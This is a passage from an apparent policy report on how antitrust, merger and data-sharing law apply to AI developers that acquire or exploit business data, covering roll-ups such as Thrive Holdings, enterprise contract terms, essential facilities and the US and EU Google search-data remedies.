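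Of these three US challenges, only Illumina/Grail ended with the companies separating, and the FTC had heard that case in its own tribunal. By September 2026, the FTC was taking merger challenges only to federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. In a future vertical case, the government would therefore have to persuade a trial judge from the start, which it failed to do in the other two. State attorneys general can also sue, and Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that they brought more merger cases of their own in that period.

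### Firewalls and other data remedies

Authorities can approve a merger on conditions. When Google bought ITA Software in 2011, the Justice Department worried about travel sites such as Kayak, which used ITA's software to find airfares and would soon compete with Google's flight search. Google agreed to keep licensing the software for five years and to continue developing it. It also had to build a firewall so that its flight search team could not use what ITA learned about the travel sites' plans. The conditions expired in 2016, and a year later Google announced that it would close the version of the software it offered to small customers.

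The European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, in December 2020. It was concerned that health data would strengthen Google's position in advertising. For ten years, Google may not use European users' Fitbit data for advertising and must store it separately from its advertising data. The Commission can extend the ban on advertising use by up to ten more years. Google also promised to keep giving other health apps free access to the data when users agree. An independent trustee checks that Google complies with these conditions.

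The Fitbit conditions restrict only one use of the data, and Google may use it for other services if users consent. A similar condition on the purchase of an accounting firm would have to mention model training. Otherwise, a developer could keep the firm's records out of its advertising or sales departments and still train on them.

Firewalls have a reasonable public record, but the evidence is biased because outsiders seldom see a breach. In a 2017 review of its own remedies, the FTC judged those for vertical mergers successful. The settlement that let Ticketmaster merge with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010 included a firewall for ticketing data and a ban on retaliating against venues. In 2019 the Justice Department accused the company of repeatedly breaking the retaliation ban. Venues can report threats made against them, but they would probably never find out that a promoter had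 looked at their ticket sales.

Training makes breaches even harder to detect. A trustee can check who opened a file, but cannot easily tell from a finished model whether that file was in its training data. The trustee would need access to the developer's training records from the day the deal closed. Even those records may start too late, since SpaceX trained on Cursor's data before buying the company.

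### Why small purchases escape review

In 2026 companies generally had to notify the US authorities of a purchase only if it was worth more than about $134 million. If Thrive Holdings had spent all of its first $1 billion on its 70 or so businesses, the average price would have been about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the threshold. The threshold applies to each deal separately, so a company can buy dozens of firms from different owners without notifying the authorities.

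A high price does not always mean a deal must be reported either. For deals below about $536 million, the requirement also depends on the size of each company. A target that makes no goods and has little revenue generally counts as large enough only if it has at least about $27 million in assets. Coefficient Bio had no known revenue, so Anthropic may not have had to report buying it, even for about $400 million.

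The agencies can challenge an unreported deal, but they have to find out about it first. A new US notification form had asked companies to describe any supply relationships between them, which would have made vertical deals easier to spot. A court struck down the form in early 2026, and the agencies were considering another attempt (Koenig 2026, *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*). The form would not have helped with purchases below the reporting threshold.

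The EU's thresholds depend on revenue, and a small accounting firm would not come close to them. EU rules do combine deals made within two years, but only if they involve the same buyer and seller, which is unusual in a roll-up. The Commission once tried to review smaller deals by accepting referrals from national authorities that could not review the deals themselves. The EU's highest court ended this practice in 2024 in Illumina/Grail. Several countries then withdrew their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with the AI startup Inflection. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and paid $650 million for a licence, which Korinek and Vipra describe as an "acquisition by proxy".

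Some national authorities can still call in small deals and refer them to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024 with the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing AI chips, and the Commission approved the deal. A country can also challenge a small purchase afterwards if the buyer is already dominant. But the EU's new guidelines include an "innovation shield" for deals involving research projects and innovative startups, provided the deals raise no competition concerns. Some purchases of small biotech or software companies by AI developers may qualify, depending on the exact conditions.

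#### Judging a series of purchases together

Under the US guidelines, when a merger is one of a series, the agencies may examine the whole series. The FTC applied this idea in 2023 when it sued US Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas. It alleged that the company had consolidated practices in the same cities and then billed insurers at its own higher rates for the acquired doctors' work. Together, the purchases allegedly gave the company the power to raise prices, even though each might have looked harmless by itself.

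In May 2024 the court ruled that the FTC's claim against US Anesthesia Partners was plausible enough to proceed, without deciding whether the FTC had proved it. The court dismissed the claim against Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that had created the company, partly because the firm by then held only a minority stake. Welsh Carson later agreed to limits on its role in the company. The dismissal suggests that OpenAI, which owns a minority of Thrive Holdings, may be harder to sue over Thrive's purchases than Thrive itself.

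Thrive's accounting deals, even taken together, would not make a strong case at present. The Texas claim was about competitors in the same local markets, and Current's share of the national market is tiny. An authority would have to find a city or a specialised service in which Current had bought a large share of the firms. It could also argue that the purchases gave one developer too much of the available data, but no court has accepted a roll-up case on that basis.

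### Hoarded data and the future market for models

An AI developer could harm competition by buying many of the best sources of data in an industry and keeping the records to itself, even if it cut no one off from its model. This could gradually make it impossible for other developers to catch up. The harm would then fall on the market for AI models, perhaps years after the purchases.

Ordinary foreclosure theory applies if rival developers need the data and the merger takes it away from them. Tax records are a weak example, because US law already stops an accounting firm from selling them for training. Buying the firm therefore takes away little that rivals could have bought, although they lose a possible partner. Rivals also still have access to thousands of other firms, which limits the harm. Under the US merger guidelines, the agencies generally infer that a company has or is approaching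 monopoly power over an input when it controls more than half of the supply. Current would need to be roughly 100 times as large to employ half of the accountants in US accounting firms.

The EU theory of entrenchment fits these acquisitions better. Under the European Commission's draft, a merger may entrench a dominant company if the acquired asset is related to the company's main market, is important for competing there and makes it harder for others to enter or expand. The draft lists data as one such possible asset and cites Google/Fitbit. The Commission also blocked the travel site Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli in 2023, because flight customers would have strengthened Booking's position in hotel reservations.

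ERT, which represents large European companies, objected in its comments on the draft that the theory was much less clear outside digital markets. But an accounting firm's or a drug company's records could still strengthen a digital platform if they improved a model that the developer sold to everyone.

The main difficulty is that the theory requires a dominant company, and several developers have models of similar quality. Suppose one developer had 60% of the market for models used in drug discovery, and it bought two large drug companies with decades of unpublished test results. The Commission could argue that the data were scarce, closely related to the model and out of rivals' reach. In the United States, the government could cite Illumina/Grail as evidence that the law protects competitors whose products are still in development. But Grail's rivals could not have run their tests without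 Illumina's machines, whereas a developer without the drug companies' data could still build a model. The government would have to prove that this model would be substantially worse.

US law lets the government wait for better evidence before challenging an acquisition. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought about 40 years earlier. The stake had helped du Pont sell paint and fabrics to the carmaker. The court held that the government could sue whenever a purchase threatened competition, even if the threat was not apparent when the purchase was made. The case involved a vertical relationship and a minority stake, so it could apply to an arrangement like OpenAI's with Thrive.

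Waiting makes the remedy less effective. A court could order the developer to sell its drug companies, but the model would keep what it had learned from their records. To restore competition, the court might also have to make the developer delete or retrain the model, or give rivals access to the data.

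## Using customers' data to compete with them

Merger law does not apply to a developer that enters an industry without buying anything in it. A company that sells a model to thousands of law firms could learn from their requests how lawyers work, then open its own legal service. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn businesses about this route, though they admit it is "unclear whether or to what extent" any developer is taking it.

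### How a supplier could become a competitor

Dinneen and Vagle describe a loop in which customers' data improves a developer's models, widening their lead over models that anyone can download. Customers then depend more on the developer, which can demand more of their data and eventually knows enough to compete with them. The developer has a motive to enter their industries because investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that they will keep growing fast, and new industries are a source of growth.

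Software, law and finance companies are the most exposed, because what their employees type into a model is close to what the companies sell. The combined requests of 500 programmers at one company could show what it will release next year, even though a single request reveals little.

If customers don't want to share their data, a developer could secretly break its contract or exploit a gap in it. At present, it would have to store the data until it trained its next model. Under continual learning, in which a model updates as people use it, the developer might not need to keep a copy, so misuse would leave less evidence. A developer with enough market power could instead refuse to supply its best model to anyone who withholds data.

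Some executives are more certain that this is happening. In July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined Palantir's Alex Karp in warning that AI developers were quietly mining their customers' know-how (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are quietly mining*). The investor Tom Chavez made a similar accusation in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (2026). But Microsoft earns money by hosting the open models that worried companies would use instead, as Landymore (2026) points out in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*.

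A developer's entry into a customer's market does not prove that it misused the customer's data. Anthropic was a supplier to Cursor when it released Claude Code, but its engineers write software and could have designed such a tool from their own experience.

A supplier that never sees the accountant's corrections or the tax authority's reply would also learn what accountants ask for, but not which answers were right. This could change if the supplier's agents enter the figures, read the rejection notices and fix the errors.

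### What the enterprise terms cover

The main protection for business customers is their contract. The table compares the standard terms of OpenAI with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No use of customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees | "may not train models on Customer Content" |
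| Permitted uses | Providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing policies and preventing abuse | Exercising its rights and performing its obligations under the contract |
| Limit on damages | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, with no compensation for lost profits |
| Changes to the terms | At least 30 days' notice if material; orders already signed are mostly exempt | 30 days' notice; not retroactive |

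The OpenAI entries come from the company's May 2025 agreement, which has been replaced by a version dated January 2026. But in August 2026, Dinneen and Vagle quoted the same main promise, and ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, recorded the same 12-month limit.

Both companies define customer content as what the customer submits and what the model returns. Dinneen and Vagle worry that Anthropic could summarise thousands of conversations for its own use, then claim that the summary was not a "response" to anybody. They also ask whether a developer could use customers' prompts to build a test for its models, since testing a model is not training it.

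These gaps are probably narrower than the paper suggests. It recommends that contracts list the uses a developer may make of content and forbid all others, and OpenAI's agreement already does this in the sentence before the promise the paper quotes. Anthropic treats customer content as confidential information, which it may use only for the purposes in the table. Summarising a law firm's prompts to design a rival service would be hard to fit within either company's permitted uses.

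Usage records, which customers do not submit themselves, are a clearer gap. The number and timing of a law firm's requests could reveal that it is expanding, even if nobody reads them. FTC staff warned in January 2024 that suppliers of AI models might infer their customers' size and growth from such records.

Another gap is that both companies may freely use customers' feedback about their services. If an accountant tells the supplier that its model keeps missing the "fair rental days" field, the message could count as feedback, even though corrections like this make deployment data valuable.

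Customers can also give AI companies permission to use their data. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) ruled out using customer content to improve its services, but the current terms allow it if the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a customer switch on a "Development Partner Mode", which allows Anthropic to train on what the customer submits. A customer therefore needs to control which of its employees can change that setting.

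Terms can get worse when a customer adopts a new product. OpenAI exempts signed orders from later changes to its terms, but if a customer uses a service launched after signing, any new terms for that service apply immediately. Anthropic already requires customers of some models to let it retain data for safety reviews, even if it had promised to store none of their data.

Anthropic's contracts also bar customers from using its services to build competing products, and OpenAI's bar them from using its outputs to develop competing models. Neither company promises in return to stay out of its customers' industries. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and financial services, though these are tools for firms in those sectors and do not replace the firms.

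### Who could detect a breach

Only the developer knows for certain what went into its training data. OpenAI (2025) lets a customer audit its handling of personal data no more than once a year, at the customer's expense and only as far as data protection law requires. An accounting firm could therefore use this clause to check how OpenAI handled the names of the firm's clients, but not whether OpenAI had learned the firm's method for reviewing partnership returns.

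A customer could test whether its prompts had been used by putting an invented term in them and asking later models what the term means. This might reveal that a model had memorised the prompts. It would be much less likely to reveal that a model had learned a general skill from them, or that a product manager had read a summary.

A customer that proves a breach might not get much compensation. Suppose an accounting group pays a developer $10 million a year and loses $30 million in profits when the developer copies its methods. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the group could not claim lost profits, and any other damages would be capped at $10 million. OpenAI's limit would not apply if the misuse was wilful, and secret training on a customer's files probably would be. Neither contract prevents a customer from seeking an order to stop the misuse.

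### Why trade secret law fits poorly

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing a secret with an AI supplier that has no duty to keep it confidential could end the protection. Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic should usually avoid this problem because their contracts make their content confidential.

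A bigger problem is that a customer must identify a specific secret. A bank could probably protect a formula for pricing loans. But a developer might learn more from a million ordinary requests, which together show how loan officers gather documents, which exceptions they allow and when they ask a manager. No single request is secret, and the bank could not simply tell a court that the collection must contain a secret somewhere. Courts can protect a compilation of public facts, but Dinneen and Vagle note that the compilation's value must still come from its secrecy.

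Even a successful claim might come too late if the secret is already part of a trained model. Dinneen and Vagle think a judge would be unlikely to order an entire model deleted over one secret, though the judge might make the developer pay royalties.

### The gap in US antitrust law

Dinneen and Vagle argue that a business would probably fail if it turned to antitrust law, either when the developer demands its data or when the developer becomes its competitor.

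The Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, deals with the exclusion of rivals. A developer that cuts off a customer for refusing to share its data may be treating that customer badly, but the customer is not yet its rival. The demand for data would become an antitrust problem if it helped the developer keep out other AI suppliers, for example through a contract that barred the customer from using those suppliers' models.

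When the developer later opens an accounting service, it adds a firm to the market, which normally counts as more competition. Using a strong position in one market to enter another is not illegal by itself. The existing firms would have to show a dangerous probability that the developer would monopolise accounting, and a monopoly is unlikely in a trade with thousands of firms.

The FTC may have more room to act, because it also enforces a ban on unfair methods of competition. Its staff wrote in 2024 that a model supplier may violate this ban if it appropriates competitively significant information from its business customers. They also wrote that a supplier that secretly trains on customers' data after promising not to may be liable for deception, and that the FTC had made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained consumer data. This was a staff opinion, not a rule or court decision.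 Businesses cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they would depend on the agency to bring a case.

### The Amazon Marketplace case

EU law can apply to the same conduct earlier, because a dominant company's exploitation of its customers can be illegal in itself. The European Commission investigated Amazon for using independent sellers' private business data to guide its own retail decisions. If a small company discovered that green phone cases sold unusually well, for example, Amazon could see this in the company's sales figures and start selling green cases before other shops noticed.

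In 2022 Amazon voluntarily committed to stop using sellers' private data in this way. Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted the same year, imposes a similar rule on the largest online platforms. Under the US approach, a seller of phone cases would have to show that Amazon was likely to monopolise that market, whereas the EU test is whether Amazon used the seller's private data to compete with it.

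A European accounting firm could not yet rely on this rule against its AI supplier, because AI services are not on the Act's list of regulated platform services, according to Dinneen and Vagle. An ordinary EU competition case would first require proof that the supplier was dominant, and could take years. Dinneen and Vagle add that companies often only partly carry out voluntary commitments, and that authorities enforce them poorly.

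### Lower prices and rival suppliers

The main reply to Dinneen and Vagle is that a developer's entry may benefit the public. Suppose the hypothetical firm charges $500 for each of its 10,000 returns and keeps 10% as profit. If a developer offers the same service for $450 and the firm matches that price, its clients save $500,000 a year and its profit disappears. Competition law is meant to allow this. Dinneen and Vagle accept that the benefits could justify the downfall of some existing businesses.

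It still matters whether the developer's knowledge came from its customers. A customer that expects the developer to copy a better method has less reason to invent one, or may keep it away from the model and lose part of the benefit of AI. A rule against misusing customers' data would still let the developer enter their industry with knowledge it had bought or developed itself.

Competition among developers also gives customers some protection. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that the two companies are competing over "zero data retention" policies and that more businesses are considering open models. Nvidia and Palantir have restricted their use of advanced models to protect intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

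The US government has obtained stronger terms than ordinary customers get, and a small accounting firm that clicks "I agree" lacks the bargaining power to do the same. In the version of OpenAI's agreement that the government approved in April 2026, the company also promises not to use content to train "any models", except for the customer's own benefit, or "otherwise for commercial advantage". That version states that the duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends, whereas the May 2025 standard agreement does not list it among the clauses that survive.

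Nadella advises customers to route requests through a gateway, software that lets them keep the records of their AI use. They can then switch suppliers or train their own models. But the outside supplier still receives every request it answers. A customer that wants to prevent this has to run an open model on computers it controls, and may have to accept a weaker model.

Competition works less well when customers cannot check what they are buying. If two developers make equally strict promises and only one keeps them, customers have no way of knowing which.

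### Proposed rules

Dinneen and Vagle leave open whether governments should regulate now, but they suggest four measures. The cheapest is a legal safe harbour that would let companies tell each other what data terms they have negotiated. They say developers have offered customers better protection after other customers' terms became known. The law would need to limit the exemption to data terms, so that competing firms could not use the discussions to coordinate their own prices.

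A more ambitious measure would forbid developers from exploiting what they learn from a customer's use unless the customer expressly consents. US telephone companies already have a similar duty. They inevitably learn whom their customers call, but they may not use that information for their own marketing or other businesses unless the customer agrees. For AI, such a duty would turn a contractual promise into a legal obligation that the developer could not remove by updating its terms.

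The telephone rule covers records that are fairly easy to define, such as the numbers a customer called. An AI law would have to specify whether it also covered summaries, usage patterns and the experience of an engineer who had worked in the customer's office. Its exception for consent would be another weakness, because a developer with by far the best model could make consent a condition of access. The law would also have to forbid that condition.

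Audits of training data would address the problem of detection. An inspector could choose 100 business customers at random and search the developer's training files for their content. This would work better against direct copying of prompts than against derived data or continual learning, and inspectors would face the same difficulty as trustees who enforce firewalls after a merger. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training for regulators, but that documentation can be accurate without revealing that a particular customer's files were used.

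The last proposal is statutory damages, which are amounts set by law that a customer could claim without proving the size of its loss. A developer that cares only about money will misuse data if

G > p × D

where G is its gain, p is the probability that it gets caught, and D is what it then has to pay. Suppose it would gain $5 million from one customer's data and has a 5% chance of getting caught. With damages capped at $10 million, the expected cost is only $500,000. Damages would have to reach $100 million to remove the incentive. If audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, $10 million would be enough.

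Audits and damages would therefore work best together. If violations were rarely detected, very large damages would mostly punish the few developers that happened to be caught, perhaps including one that had mislabelled a folder by accident. A fixed sum per violation could also add up to an absurd total if each of a million prompts counted separately.

A duty that covered only suppliers' use of customer data would not restrict a developer that owned the accounting firm, because the records would come from its own business. Tax and privacy law would still protect the firm's clients, but the developer could train its models on the staff's know-how. Strict rules for suppliers could therefore give developers another reason to buy firms.

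## Whether rivals could demand the data: essential facilities and sharing orders

If a developer buys a business and refuses to share its records, rivals could ask a court to order access. They would argue that the records are an essential facility, meaning an asset they need to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. For the tax records of an accounting group like Current, this argument would almost certainly fail in both the United States and the EU. A US court and the European Commission have each ordered Google to share search data with competitors, but on other legal grounds.

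### The US cases

The essential facilities doctrine began with *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railway companies had bought the bridges, the ferry and the terminals at St. Louis, so competitors could not take trains through the city without the group's cooperation. The Supreme Court let the group keep these facilities but made it admit other railways on equal terms.

In *Otter Tail* (1973), several towns in the upper Midwest wanted to run their own electricity systems. The company that had been supplying them refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Court held that the company had illegally used its control of the power lines to stop the towns from replacing it.

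A federal appeals court turned such cases into a test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls but could reach most customers only through AT&T's local networks. Under the test, a claimant must prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

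In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that had stopped cooperating with a smaller rival, without relying on the essential-facilities doctrine. The company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the rival its lift tickets even at the full retail price. The rival's market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Court reasoned that a company that turns down profitable sales may be accepting a loss to weaken its rival.

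The Court took a narrower view of the duty to share in *Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications law required Verizon to share parts of its local network, and a rival's customer complained that Verizon handled the rival's orders badly. The Court found no antitrust violation. It placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of the law and noted that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine. It warned that forced sharing may discourage investment and help competitors collude, and that judges are poorly equipped to set prices and terms. It added that an essential-facilities claim should fail where a regulator can already order access.

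Lower courts still use the MCI test, but claimants have rarely won since *Trinko*. Their best chance is a case that resembles *Aspen Skiing*, in which a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement without a good business reason.

### The European cases

EU law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and refusing to give access can be an abuse. In *Magill* (1995), Irish and British broadcasters each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a magazine from covering all the channels. The EU's highest court ruled against them because they were the only source of the listings, were blocking a new product that viewers wanted, and had no good reason to refuse. The listings were a by-product of running a television channel, much as corrections are a by-product of preparing tax returns.

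*Bronner* (1998) made such claims much harder to win. A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a large competitor's national home-delivery network. The court held that access must be indispensable, and that the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access. The newspaper had to show that a second network would be unviable even for a publisher with about as many readers as the network's owner, so being too small to build one itself was not enough.

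*IMS Health* (2004) concerned data directly. IMS reported medicine sales using a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas, and a rival wanted to use the same map. The court said that refusing to license intellectual property is an abuse only if the rival plans a new product that customers want, the refusal is unjustified, and the refusal would eliminate all competition in the market. But it told the national court to consider how much drug companies had helped design the map and how costly it would be for them to switch to another.

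In *Microsoft* (2007), a lower EU court applied these conditions less strictly. Microsoft had withheld information that competitors needed to make their server software work well with Windows. The court accepted that the refusal held back technical development, even though no one could identify a specific product it had blocked. It also accepted that a threat to effective competition was enough, even though a few rivals remained in the market.

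The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 went further for platforms. Google had refused to let an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work on Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a claimant need not show that access is indispensable if the dominant company built the platform for other businesses as well as for itself. The claimant need only show that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

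### Tax records and drug trials

The table applies the MCI test to Current and to a hypothetical case in which an AI developer owns the companies that ran most of the drug trials for one disease, including unpublished failed trials.

| Question | Current's tax records | The drug-trial records |
|---|---|---|
| Does a monopolist control them? | No, Current has less than 1% of the market | Possibly, if no similar records exist elsewhere |
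| Can rivals duplicate them? | Yes, through other firms or commissioned tasks | Hardly, because new trials would take years |
| Has the owner refused access? | No rival is known to have asked | Yes, if it cancelled existing licences |
| Could it share them? | With great difficulty | Probably, after removing patients' identities |

The claim against Current is weakest on the first two questions. Thrive Holdings put together more than 50 accounting firms in less than two years, which is good evidence that another buyer could do the same. Under *Bronner*, a rival would have to show that collecting such records was unviable even for a company of Current's size, but Current has shown that it is viable.

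The tax code's confidentiality rules make an exception for court orders, so a judge could in theory order disclosure. But a judge is unlikely to give a competitor thousands of households' returns without the households' consent.

The claim for the drug records is much stronger, partly because repeating a failed trial would expose patients to a treatment that somebody already knows does not work. As in a merger case, the hardest part would be proving that models trained without the records were substantially worse. If the owner had licensed the records to several developers before the purchase and then cancelled every licence at a loss, those developers could also rely on *Aspen Skiing*. If the drug companies had always kept the records secret, a US claim would probably fail, even though the records would be just as valuable.

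*Android Auto* would help few of these claimants, because an accounting firm keeps its correction logs for its own use. Cursor is closer to the platform in that case, since outside developers' models run inside it. If SpaceX were dominant in coding tools and removed a developer's model from Cursor, the developer could cite the judgment to seek the model's return. Success would let the developer reach Cursor's users again but would not give it Cursor's past logs.

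### United States v. Google

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. The violation lay in these contracts, not in withholding data, which Google had no duty to share.

Data mattered because the contracts kept rivals from collecting enough of their own. The court found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Bing would have needed more than 17 years to gather as much user data as Google gathered in 13 months. In one sample of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

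In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show that it plans to invest in competing with Google. AI companies can qualify. Qualified competitors get a one-time copy of parts of Google's index, such as web addresses and the date Google last visited each page. They also get the user data behind two ranking systems, but not advertising data.

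Some of the evidence, however, suggested that scale mattered less. RankEmbed, one of the two ranking systems, was trained on a hundredth of the data used for earlier systems, yet produced better results. A competitor with far fewer users could presumably benefit from similar methods.

The order rests on the principle that a company should not keep what it gained from an illegal monopoly. *Trinko* limits what counts as a violation, but it places much less limit on what a court can order after finding one. An AI developer could therefore lose exclusive control of its data if it had broken the law in some other way, such as by paying most accounting software companies to exclude rival models.

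Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that Google can otherwise buy future defaults with the profits of its past conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict reversed. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins on that point, the data-sharing order will be overturned too.

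The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the order. Google complains that the government is asking for more than Judge Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

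Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies do not match the severity of Google's conduct. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

### Article 6(11) and Google's search data

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising its users' personal data. The law treats this data as a barrier to entry, so a rival does not have to prove that the data is indispensable or that Google abused its position.

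Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. It found one licensee, which bought only a small sample, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). The data were on average four and a half months old when delivered, and a large company would have paid €9.9 million for a full quarter of data. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule and a second threshold for results removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, including nearly all the rare ones that a small search engine most needs.

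On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified in detail what Google must provide to comply with an existing duty. The Commission notes that such a decision carries no fine. The main change is that Google must check the parts of a query separately. For example, if only one person had ever searched for "bus from dundrum to red cow", Google's own method would have dropped the query. Under the new method, Google keeps it if more than 50 signed-in users have included each word in their searches and the query is not unusually long. The Commission estimates that the test for rare words removes only 10% to 20% of distinct queries.

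Google must also remove account names and exact times, and it may link no more than three of a user's searches. It must report the user's location, language and device so that at least 1,000 users share the same combination. Rivals receive the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. Each rival may have access for up to five years but must delete the records after 13 months.

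Google argued that AI chatbots are not search engines and should not get the data. The Commission disagreed, because a chatbot that looks things up has a search component that crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any other search engine. It was also concerned that Google's advantage in search would extend to its own chatbots. A company like OpenAI can therefore apply if it has at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU, passes an independent audit and meets the other conditions.

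However, recipients may use the data only to improve search. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* states that they may not train general-purpose AI models on it. A developer seeking an accounting group's corrections would usually want them to train such models, so the EU's most detailed data-sharing order excludes the most important use here.

| | US order | EU decision |
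|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Remedy for an illegal monopoly | A standing duty under Article 6(11) |
| Data | Parts of the index, and user data behind two ranking systems | Anonymised queries, rankings, views and clicks |
| Advertising | No data | Position of ads and clicks on them, but not their web addresses |
| Price | Marginal cost, by PPC Land's account | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
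| Position in early December 2026 | Appeals by both sides | Challenge by Google; final prices due by January 2027 |

Google challenged the decision on 29 September 2026. It also asked the EU court in Luxembourg to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google's main reason for urgency, reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), is that the harm could not be undone. This is hard to dismiss, because nobody can reliably recall a dataset once competitors have trained ranking systems on it. But a long suspension would also harm rivals, which have had no useful dataset since the duty took effect in March 2024. Google had until November to finish the new dataset and until January to set final prices, so the decision has so far produced no evidence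 about whether sharing helps competitors.

### Who would still collect the data

Google keeps its click data when a competitor receives a copy, which is the basic argument for sharing non-rival data. Companies may also refuse to pool data when the resulting better products would drive down their prices, as in Tong and Manea's model. But the benefit to competition may be small. When economists simulated giving Google's click data to Bing, Google's market share stayed the same, though a newcomer with almost no data would gain more than Bing.

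The main objection is that a company will collect less data if it has to share it. This objection is weak for clicks, which Google would record anyway to run its own service, but stronger for records that somebody has to pay for. Suppose the hypothetical accounting firm spends $300,000 a year on second accountants, and the resulting labels are worth $500,000 a year to its owner if nobody else has them, but $250,000 if three rivals have them too.

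| Arrangement | Value to the owner | Owner's cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the labels | $500,000 | $300,000 | +$200,000 |
| Rivals pay only for copying | $250,000 | $300,000 | −$50,000 |
| Rivals pay equal shares of the full cost | $250,000 | $75,000 | +$175,000 |

In the second case, the owner would stop paying the accountants, and nobody would have the labels. Equal shares would preserve most of the incentive. The Commission's price formula is closer to the second case because it excludes the cost of collecting the data, though it allows an extra margin if Google can show that its own use of the data does not cover that cost. The accounting firm could meet a similar condition, but a capped margin might not cover the full $50,000. The incentive problem would be far worse for drug trials, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if the price were based on the cost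 of copying.

Google also objected that rivals could use its data to imitate its ranking system. Google's logs would show which results it chose for each query, and training on those choices would be similar to distilling the system. An accounting group could make the same objection if it had to reveal what its model proposed for each return. A regulator could reduce this problem by excluding the proposals from the shared data. Rivals might lose little from the exclusion, since Tencent's CodeBuddy improved without training on its own rejected suggestions.

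### Privacy, price and updating

Google's public case against the EU decision is mainly about privacy. It says it would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The company claimed its security team took less than two hours to link some searches to named people under the April draft of the scheme.

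The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, had tested the data without the required security controls, and had picked out worst cases. In a week of searches from across the European Economic Area, Google found about 2,400 that contained both a name and an exact address, before applying the test for rare words. PPC Land also reports that the Commission's outside experts mistakenly put the chance of correctly linking very similar searches, in groups of 5,000, at 20%, when it was about 50%. The Commission says this did not affect the experts' conclusions, because the greater danger comes from linking unrelated searches into a profile of one person, where the success rate was close to that of guessing.

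Tax returns would be much harder to anonymise than searches. A search contains a few words, while a return in the earlier example has 150 fields, and hardly any two households would have the same figures in all of them. A rule that 1,000 people must share each combination would remove nearly every return, especially the complicated ones that rivals most want. The group could instead share individual corrections without the amounts, such as a note that the model had missed the fair rental days field. That would protect clients better but remove much of the context that explains the correction.

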